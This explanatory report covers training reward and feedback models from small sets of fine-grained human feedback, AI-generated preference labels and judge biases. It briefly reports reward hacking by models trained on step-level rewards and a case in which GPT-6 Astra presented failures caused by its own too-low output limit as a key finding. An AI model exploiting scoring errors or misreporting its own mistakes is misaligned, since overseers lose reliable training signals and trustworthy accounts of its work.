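# Training AI feedback models on scarce fine-grained human feedback to scale preference data

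## Preference data, fine-grained feedback and feedback models

Developers first pre-train a large language model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then post-train it to be an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training requires judgements about which answers are better. The simplest judgement is a choice between two answers, but a person can also mark the sentence that is wrong, explain the error or rewrite the passage. These detailed judgements carry more information but tend to cost more, so some developers collect a small number of them, train a second model to produce the same kind of judgement, and use it to assess far more answers than their annotators could.

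The approach builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early and influential case. Labellers wrote example answers to customers' prompts and compared outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained a model to predict which output the labellers would prefer, then used those predictions to fine-tune the language model GPT-3. The result was InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger.

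### From a preference pair to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score answers that nobody has compared. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Lambert works through in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook:

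P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5. Only the gap matters: adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward of 3 means little until another answer to the same prompt has one too. Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model found the annotator's actual choice improbable:

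loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that A wins. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the gap in the opposite direction a little more than twice as strongly (a gradient of size 0.69 rather than 0.31). Once the gap reaches 3 in favor of the annotator's choice, the loss is only 0.05 and the pair has almost no further effect on training.

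The finished reward model can then train a language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the language model close to its starting version, because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave out the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, keeps the loss above but replaces r(answer) with

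β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

where β sets the strength of the pull towards the starting version. The language model thus trains directly on the pairs and serves as its own reward model. Separate reward models remain useful for other jobs. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, list selecting training data and ranking several candidate answers before a user sees one. Sampling N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one is best-of-N.

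### One flawed answer, five forms of feedback

None of this machinery needs to know why an answer won. Take a user who asks when the Titanic sank and how many people survived. Answer A reads: "The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912. About 1,500 people survived. The ship came from a Belfast shipyard." The date is right, but 1,500 is roughly the number who died, and the user did not ask about the shipyard. Answer B reads: "It sank in April 1912, and about 700 people survived." An annotator could respond to answer A in any of these ways:

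| Form | What the annotator produces | What a learner can get from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | B is better than A | B should score higher | Where A fails, why, and how badly |
| Scores per quality | Correctness 2 of 5, coherence 5 of 5 | The facts are at fault and the writing is fine | Which fact |
| Marked span | "About 1,500 people survived": false. "The ship came from a Belfast shipyard": irrelevant | The place and type of each error | The true figure |
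| Written critique | "The date is right, but 1,500 is the death toll; about 700 survived. Drop the shipyard." | The cause of the error and the repair | How much each fault should count |
| Correction | "The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912. About 700 people survived." | A text to imitate, and a new pair in which it beats the original | The reason for each change |

Fine-grained feedback is any feedback that goes beyond a bare choice between answers. It identifies what is good or bad in an answer and, in its more detailed forms, where those strengths or faults occur. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a pairwise choice leaves out, among other things, the degree of a preference and the reasons for it. A graded choice recovers the degree. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators pick from a scale running from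 "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, with no option for a tie, and write a justification.

The same annotators had also scored each answer separately, so comparing their scores with their preferences shows what the scores miss. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Scores also don't show where an answer goes wrong. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) points out that a low correctness score is little help when the answer is thousands of words long.

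A good critique can show where an error is and how to fix it. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which is about correcting video captions, requires a critique to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. "Answer A contains a mistake" would meet only the first requirement.

Combining two forms of feedback can produce a better reward model than using either alone. In the HelpSteer2 work, Wang and colleagues trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model on different forms of feedback about the same answers, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two answers. Accuracy was 91.5% with choices alone, 92.7% with choices weighted by their strength, and 93.0% with helpfulness scores alone. Training on the scores first and then on the weighted choices raised accuracy to 93.7%.

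A model that learned to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1%, while one that learned to output only the verdict scored 90.0%. Most of the drop was on mathematics and code, and the justifications helped slightly on the hardest conversational comparisons. This result is evidence against training a model to imitate written reasons, but not against other uses of them.

### What detailed feedback costs

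Bare choices can be cheap to collect. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers paid $1,000 for 2,000 choices and 4,000 ratings of single answers, or about 17 cents per judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each pair took ten seconds to five minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Lambert estimates that a piece of human preference data now costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, while an AI label (a judgement made by a model instead of a person) costs less than a cent.

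Estimates of the extra cost of detail differ enormously:

- For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items in each of two datasets. A bare judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average. Talking through the reasons afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes, about five times as long.
- CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed a bare choice at 419 seconds. The full protocol, in which annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, took 455 seconds, only 9% more.
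- Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, found no difference. Marking errors and stating preferences each took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65.

Reading time probably explains most of the gap. CH-Wang's annotators had to read a source document, a deliberately hard question and two long answers before they could choose, so highlighting added little to the total time. When a choice takes under a minute, any explanation adds proportionally much more. In Wu's study, preference labeling and error marking each took six minutes, but the preference labels covered all six pairings of four answers, while the error marking covered only one answer.

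Expert critiques are among the most demanding kinds of feedback to collect. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code written by a model, and the median critique took about fifty minutes. Corrections require someone to write better text as well as find the faults. The HelpSteer3 training data contain written comments on 81,642 answers but human edits of only 14,461, partly because the team did not send answers for editing when most annotators found them perfect or beyond repair.

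Annotators also have to agree with one another. Wu and colleagues found higher agreement on specific kinds of error than on overall preference, because the definitions were more concrete. But agreement on the exact boundaries of a marked passage was low in their data, and negligible in that of CH-Wang and colleagues, who had not asked annotators to mark every fault. Annotators may have left faulty sentences unmarked in such a dataset, and a model that treats those sentences as correct will learn from false labels.

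### The common recipe

Because critiques are expensive, only a small fraction of preference data comes with them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, start from that imbalance. They had 12,000 preference pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs of outcome-only data, which record the winner but not the reason, and they set out to extend what the critiques teach to the larger set. Their system is one version of a recipe with four steps:

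1. Collect a small set of fine-grained human feedback.
2. Train a feedback model on it. Given a prompt and one or more answers, this model produces the kind of judgement the annotators produced: marks, scores, critiques or labels.
3. Run the feedback model over a much larger pool, either of answers nobody has judged or of outcome-only pairs.
4. Filter the results and train on what remains.

A developer could skip the first two steps and prompt a general language model to judge. Another shortcut, with outcome-only data, is to train a judge on the recorded winners alone. Li and colleagues explain why training on winners alone falls short for a generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving its verdict. Only two verdicts are possible, so a careless critique will often end in the right one, and training that rewards right verdicts then reinforces the careless critique as well.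 Human critiques provide a reference for checking the model's reasoning during training.

The saving depends on what the feedback model learns in the second step. If it learns the annotators' standards, each human critique influences how many other answers are judged, but if it learns a quirk, the third step copies that quirk across the whole pool. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI-generated preferences have little noise and a lot of bias. Annotators' individual mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a feedback model biased towards long answers will consistently favour them, and a filter that relies on the same model won't correct this.

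Filtering can greatly reduce noise. HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three most similar judgements for each task, discarded tasks where those three still diverged widely, and then dropped the near-ties. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Shared bias doesn't produce this kind of disagreement, so detecting it requires an outside check, such as fresh human judgements.

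### Labels, critiques and rewards

A feedback model can yield three different products, and its mistakes have different consequences in each.

**Labels** are judgments by the feedback model that developers store and train on later, such as a choice between answers, a score for an answer, or marks on the steps of a solution. Before training, developers can inspect the labels, throw some out, or send doubtful cases back to people.

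The reader of a **critique** can be a person or another model. McAleese and colleagues built a code critic at OpenAI that gave contractors a draft review to work from, and the contractors commonly deleted some of its comments. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had one model write an answer, a second comment on it, and a third revise it using the comments. A critique with one false complaint may still be useful if the reader can tell which complaint is false.

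**Rewards** from a feedback model act directly on the language model during training, without a person in between. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error and delivered two of the three rewards after each sentence or part of a sentence, so that the language model received the penalty close to the words that caused it. Li and colleagues reward a judge for the quality of its critique as well as for its verdict. A reward for the reasoning, and not only for the result, is called a process reward. A flawed feedback model does the most harm when it is used to give rewards, because training favors whatever scores well and the language model can learn to exploit errors in the scoring. Zhong and colleagues report that models which score individual reasoning steps often run into this problem, known as reward hacking.

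## How good AI labels are when no human feedback has trained the labeller

A developer can skip the first two steps of the recipe and get labels very cheaply by prompting a general language model to judge. A feedback model trained on human critiques is worth its cost only if its labels are better.

Here, "no human feedback" means that LLM judges have not been trained on human judgements for the labelling task itself. Companies have still post-trained most of these models on human preferences of some kind.

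### Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback

In December 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, the first prominent attempt to replace people's preference labels with a model's. They wrote a short list of principles in plain English, called a constitution. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers against one of the principles and rewrote them, and they fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Then, to label preferences, a model read two answers and a principle, and the probabilities it gave for choosing each answer became the label.

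Anthropic used these AI labels only for harmlessness. It trained its reward model on about 183,000 of them, together with about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that Anthropic never compared AI and human labels directly, so its work didn't show whether AI labels were a fair substitute.

*UltraFeedback* (2023), by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, used no human labellers. The team collected about 64,000 prompts and four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then provided all the fine-grained feedback, scoring every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness and writing a critique. Developers of open models quickly adopted the dataset, partly because no human-labelled dataset was as large and detailed.

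### Google's comparison of AI and human labels

In a study first released in 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used three tasks that already had human preference pairs: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, the largest PaLM 2 model. They then used each reward model to train a separate copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. Google had trained the labeller to follow instructions but had not yet applied reinforcement learning to it, so this study comes closer than most to testing a labeller without human preference training.

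The judge's prompt starts with instructions that either simply ask which answer is better or resemble the detailed guidelines human annotators get. It may then include a few worked examples, followed by the text, the two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers read the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescale them to add up to one. In some versions, the judge first writes out its reasons, and the researchers add these to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

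Judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first. When B comes first, it gives B 0.60 and therefore A 0.40, so the average for A is 0.55. Averaging removes the 0.15 that the judge had added to whichever answer came first.

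The reward model trains on the probability of 0.55 that A is better, rather than a hard label that A wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, this probability corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, so a near-tie has little influence.

| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with human labels, best prompt | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| People prefer the AI-label model to the starting model | 71% | 63% | – |
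| People prefer the human-label model to the starting model | 73% | 64% | – |
| People prefer the AI-label model to the human-label model | 50% | 52% | – |
| Answers that people rate harmless | – | – | AI labels 88%, human labels 76%, starting model 64% |

Human evaluators showed no significant preference between the two trained models on summaries or helpfulness, with win rates of 50% and 52%. On harmlessness, they found the model trained on AI labels clearly safer. The AI judge had disagreed with the original annotators on more than a quarter of the harmlessness pairs, so some of the original human labels were probably poor.

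The 78% overstates how well the judge does, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, and those pairs are easier. This also weakens their comparison with the 73–77% at which people agreed with one another on the same summary dataset. The 69% and 72% come from pairs that were not filtered by confidence.

The size of the judge affected its agreement with people much more than the wording of the prompt did. PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78.0% of the summaries, the next size down on 73.8%, and PaLM 2 XS on 62.7%. Asking for reasons first added 1.4 points on summaries when the instructions were short. Two worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but examples lowered agreement on the other tasks, and eight of them reduced it on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

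Lee and colleagues also used the weak PaLM 2 XS judge to label the training data. People preferred the resulting model to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the large judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. A labeller that disagrees with people on more than a third of easy pairs can therefore still produce a useful reward model, provided enough of its mistakes cancel out. In a separate test of two sets of AI labels, the set that agreed more with people produced the better model, though the researchers caution that two models are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

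Another variant removes the reward model. The judge instead scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, people preferred this variant's answers to those of the model trained with a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers and becomes less accurate as training changes those answers.

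Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also mixed the two and got no improvement over human labels alone. This is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to add AI labels to existing human data, although they tried only some ways of combining the two.

### Is the judge teaching preferences or just better answers?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) raises a serious objection to results of this kind. In a common pipeline, a developer fine-tunes a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trains it further on preference labels from GPT-4. Some improvement is expected in the second stage because GPT-4 is the stronger teacher. When Sharma and colleagues instead fine-tuned models directly on GPT-4's answers, with no preference stage, the models beat the existing AI-feedback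 pipelines. They attribute virtually all of the preference stage's apparent gain to the mismatch between the two teachers. The gains also varied widely with the model being trained, the judge and the test.

A stronger teacher can explain Google's result only partly. The gain persisted when the labeller was PaLM 2 XS, which was no larger than the model being trained. On helpful dialogue, Google also used the same model as both judge and starting point, with direct scoring, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time, which a stronger teacher cannot explain.

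The objection still applies to the large judge. Lee and colleagues report no comparison with a small model fine-tuned on PaLM 2 L's own summaries, which might have done as well with less effort. A developer with access to a strong model should try fine-tuning on its answers before using it to label preferences.

### How often people agree with each other

All these agreement figures need to be compared with how often humans agree with one another. In the InstructGPT work, OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a second group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed on about 77%.

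It is tempting to treat 73% as a ceiling for judges, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the chance p that each is right is about 0.84. A judge that was always right would therefore match a single annotator's label 84% of the time, and a judge that matches it 73% of the time is about as good as one more annotator. The majority label of three such annotators is right 93% of the time, and a fourth annotator would match it on about 79% of pairs. These numbers are approximate, because real annotators share tastes and some pairs are harder than others. Even so, they show that a judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the labels came from one person or several,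 and which pairs the researchers threw out.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, four people and GPT-3.5 compared the same 500 pairs of answers, with "equal" as a third option. The fourth person matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 matched it 60.5% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". With 500 pairs, a gap of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance.

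On ratings from 1 to 7, GPT-3.5 missed the people's average by 0.9 points, while the fourth person missed it by 1.08. GPT-3.5's smaller error is less impressive than it seems, because a rater who stays near the middle of the usual range will rarely be far from an average. GPT-3.5 mostly gave fives and sixes and almost never a seven, while people often gave sevens.

The same study found that the human feedback used to judge AI labels is inconsistent. The researchers converted each annotator group's ratings into preferences (a 5 beats a 4) and compared them with the group's choices when it saw both answers together. The two disagreed in 58% of comparisons for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5.

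The disagreement rate, which is more than half, overstates how often people reversed themselves, because it also counts pairs that were tied in the ratings but not in the choice, or the reverse. Tied ratings are common when most scores are near the top of the scale. The inconsistent pairs were also closer in perceived quality. But part of the conflict was real, because people gave more credit to dense, detailed answers when rating them one at a time and cared more about accuracy when comparing two.

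The conflict also appeared in the trained systems. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each for best-of-N selection. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained model raised the win rate over the base model by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the choice-trained model's gain was 4 points and the rating-trained model's was 5. So a developer who collects AI labels in one format and tests with the other may lose most of the measured improvement, even if the labeller's quality hasn't changed.

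The AI labels were at least much cheaper than human ones. GPT-3.5 produced 24,600 ratings for $150, or about 0.6 cents each, and 46,500 choices, each made with the options in both orders, for $600, or about 1.3 cents each. The same team paid people about 17 cents per label.

### Prompted judges since 2025

Judges have improved a good deal since PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but unevenly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of general models as prompted judges, with no special training for the task. Of the four test sets selected here from its results, HelpSteer3 covers general assistant work, including code, and the other three cover writing.

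| Judge | HelpSteer3 | LitBench | WQ_Arena | WPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 76% | 63% | 59% |
| o3 | 83% | 72% | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 72% | 65% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 76% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 65% | 58% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74% | 62% | 61% | 64% |

GPT-5's 82% on HelpSteer3 is a strong score. The dataset's labels went through much the same agreement filter as those of HelpSteer2-Preference, which makes the test easier than matching one annotator on every example. Even so, GPT-5 probably labels this data about as well as a careful individual annotator.

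The results in the last column, for WritingPreferenceBench (WPB), are quite different. Its pairs of creative texts are matched for correctness and length, so that they differ only in writing quality. GPT-5 gets 59%, where chance is 50%. Greater general ability helps very little on this benchmark. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model, trails GPT-5 by nine points on HelpSteer3 but beats it by more than four on WPB.

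Judges do seem able to assess some writing. On LitBench, which compares short stories from Reddit and takes its labels from readers' votes, GPT-5 reaches 76%, and stronger models score higher than weaker ones. Perhaps popular stories differ from unpopular ones in ways that a model can detect, such as having a coherent plot, and the matching in WPB removes most such differences. People may also agree less on the WPB pairs, which would lower the best score any judge could get.

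These judges date from 2025. Newer models are far more capable at most things, but a test of research judgement suggests that their judging has not improved as much. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can identify which of two proposals for experiments experienced AI safety researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, so a judge's preference for its own style would not favour either one.

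To get usable labels, researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion. After it, estimated agreement was 68% among the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

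Baig and colleagues report that frontier models agreed with the labels on about 41% to 60% of those 92 pairs, with Claude Fable 5 the highest at 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were near chance, despite being among the best models at general agent work. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so the models' ranking means very little. The gap between the best model and the researchers is more reliable, though they think future models could close it.

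Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one addressed it.

One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the model. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 used few words of reasoning and had no web search. Another reader asked whether models would improve if they could debate as the researchers did. Both points are reasonable if TASTE is meant to measure the best that models can do. They matter less for labelling at scale, where the judge has little time for each pair.

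*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the expert baseline's results with less than half the compute (an efficiency factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37), so a general weakness at research does not explain models' errors in judging unrun proposals. But in TasteVal, a model that has a bad idea sees the bad result and can try something else. A model gets no such correction when it judges unrun proposals or labels a large pool of answers.

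### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The most important property of a labeller's mistakes is whether they are random or systematic, and accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose a labeller should always prefer the better answer but flips 20% of its labels at random. A reward model trained on enough of these labels will score the better answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The noise makes this gap smaller, but the model still ranks the answers correctly. If the wrong 20% are instead exactly the pairs in which the worse answer is much longer, the reward model can learn to favour length, and more labels from the same labeller only reinforce that bias.

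Position bias is the easiest bias to handle. Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the answers and measured how often a judge still chose the same position. PaLM 2 L did so on 18% of pairs and PaLM 2 XS on 56%. Averaging the two orders turns most of these cases into near-ties. *Peering Through Preferences* used a stricter rule and recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5's choice changed with the order. Both methods need two calls per pair and lose some information, but they avoid teaching the reward model to prefer whichever answer came first.

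Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) had one model answer the same questions under different instructions. With a GPT-4 model as judge, its win rate was 22.9% when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to answer at length. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

The bias toward longer answers is not universal, since in *Peering Through Preferences* neither people nor GPT-3.5 chose answers that were noticeably longer on average. People can show the bias too. Lee and colleagues found that training on either human or AI labels made answers longer, and on a fourth dataset the gains from both kinds of label largely vanished once they corrected for length.

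Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) used human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to account for real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers higher than the quality warranted, and they also favoured answers from other models made by their own companies.

Current models still have this problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work.

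*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The equivalent misjudgement in a labelling pipeline is a judge rewarding its own habits in whatever model it trains.

Language models used as judges also tend to accept bad outputs, a less familiar bias than these three. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, tested how well language models check other models' feedback on students' Python programs. They recognised 96% of the valid outputs but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. If 80% of the outputs are valid, a judge with those rates is right about 82% of the time, even though it accepts more than three-quarters of the invalid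 outputs.

Adding more judges did not fully solve this, because a majority vote keeps the leaning towards approval if most judges share it. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the Singapore group's project page, compares majority voting with a method that uses a small set of human labels to estimate each judge's bias and subtract it. The correction had a lower maximum error than every voting scheme, even with the smallest amount of human data the group tried. *Beyond Consensus* reports the correction's maximum error as 1.2 percentage points, about half the error of the best combination of 14 models.

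Two further results suggest the same limit on unaided judges. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found that prompted judges often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports almost no gain when language models curated preference data without human guidance.

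## Human marks on text spans and solution steps

Researchers have trained reward models on marked errors mainly in prose, where annotators highlight a phrase or sentence, and in mathematics, where they judge each step of a solution. In mathematics, several models trained on AI labels now outperform those trained on the best-known set of human labels. Whether human labels are still worth buying depends partly on why this happens.

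### Marks on prose

Wu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer ambiguous factual questions in a short paragraph, using passages supplied with each question. They first fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered the remaining training questions, and annotators marked errors in about 2,800 of its answers. They looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, facts that were false or that the passages did not support, and missing information.

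Each type of error has its own reward model. For the relevance model, the researchers split the answer at sentence ends, commas and semicolons. The model takes the question and answer as input and classifies each piece as faulty or clean. In the training data, a piece counts as faulty if any marked span overlaps it, so disagreements about exact boundaries matter little. The factual model does the same for whole sentences and also takes the passages as input. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, and was trained on pairs in which one answer left out less than the other.

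During reinforcement learning, a clean piece earns +1 and a faulty one −1, and the researchers multiply relevance rewards by 0.3 and factual rewards by 0.5. Take the flawed Titanic answer from the first section:

- "The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912" is relevant and true, so it earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.
- "About 1,500 people survived" is relevant but false: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.
- "The ship came from a Belfast shipyard" is irrelevant but true: −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2.

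A reward model trained on whole-answer preferences would give one number at the end, so the language model would get no direct signal about which words affected it. But the last line shows a weakness, because a true sentence that nobody asked for still gets a positive reward. The weights therefore matter a lot. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight to 0.2, answers became longer, more factual and more complete. Raising it to 0.4 made them shorter and less complete. Without the relevance model, answers grew by 76% and copied heavily from the passages.

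The reward models were mediocre. The relevance model classified 69.6% of pieces correctly and the factual model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while a reward model trained on the same annotators' overall preferences picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. Since both of these models chose between two answers, the gap is a reasonable sign that it is easier to learn which answer is more complete than which is better overall.

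Human evaluators then compared the trained language models on 200 test questions. The model trained on marked errors made fewer errors of every type than the one trained on preferences. It gave the more complete answer on 19.5% of questions and the less complete one on 9.5%, and the two models tied on the rest. The preference-trained model's answers were more irrelevant and repetitive than those of the model it started from.

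The gain in overall quality is much less certain. Evaluators preferred the model trained on marked errors for 61 questions (30.5%) and the preference-trained model for 49 (24.5%). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

A second experiment separates the effect of locating an error from the effect of naming its type. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model. In one version the classifier scored only the finished text, while in the other it scored the text after every sentence and the model was rewarded for any drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. The highest toxicity among four samples averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward at the end and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Both versions used the same classifier, so the improvement came from putting the reward near the words responsible.

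### Preference pairs from edits

Correcting a marked fault also gives a preference pair, made up of the original text and the corrected version. The two are nearly identical, so it is much clearer what the preference is about.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, used such pairs to train a reward model that scores every token (a word or part of a word). An answer's reward is the average over its tokens, and training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on the edited and original versions. Suppose an edit only changes "1,500" to "700" and the length stays the same. If the unchanged tokens keep the same rewards, those rewards cancel out, and the difference between the two versions' rewards comes only from the changed tokens. The model can therefore learn which words matter without anyone marking them.

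A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained this way gave better answers than an older OpenAI model 51.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for conventional RLHF. A version that used the edited pairs but gave only one reward per answer reached 51.2%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the edits rather than from scoring individual tokens, though token rewards halved the time that reinforcement learning took.

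However, this is weak evidence about human feedback because Claude 2 made all the edits in the experiment, although the method allows for human editors. A Claude model also judged the results, so some of the gain could come from the judge rating text in its own style more highly.

In a December 2025 study by CH-Wang and colleagues, human annotators marked passages they disliked in 277 long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same model then rewrote each answer one marked passage at a time, from left to right, producing a new version each time. The 1,303 marked passages gave 1,303 pairs of consecutive versions, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the later version in each pair.

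They compared this with several simpler ways of building pairs. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 1383 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by an annotator | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with the first fault fixed | 277 | 1525 |
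| Original answer and the fully rewritten version | 277 | 1612 |
| Neighbouring versions in the chain, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| Neighbouring versions in the chain, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the full chain's 169-point lead over ordinary pairs corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on 263 human judgements of answers to 40 prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. The differences between the last three rows are well within the noise. So the study supports using marks and rewrites over ordinary rankings, but it does not show that splitting the rewrite into steps helps.

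Nearly identical pairs can also be hard to train on. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO could make the model degenerate badly when they trained it on single-passage edits, and they switched to a variant designed for such pairs.

Their method gets more out of a small number of human marks, but it has no feedback model to extend them to answers that nobody has read. They suggest that a language model could mark the passages too, but they haven't tried it. For now, people mark every passage and the language model only rewrites, so ten times as much data would need ten times as much marking.

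### PRM800K: human labels on mathematical steps

Mathematical solutions are easier to mark than prose because they come in steps, and most steps are either right or wrong. In the best-known project of this kind, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labeled steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

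Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is correct but doesn't move the solution forward. The labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. Before starting, each labeller had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

Labellers stopped at the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention because it treats the correctness of later steps as ambiguous. A later calculation may be flawless but start from a false number. Stopping early also limits the labellers' work. Checking whether a whole solution is correct already requires looking for its first mistake, so recording where that mistake is adds little work.

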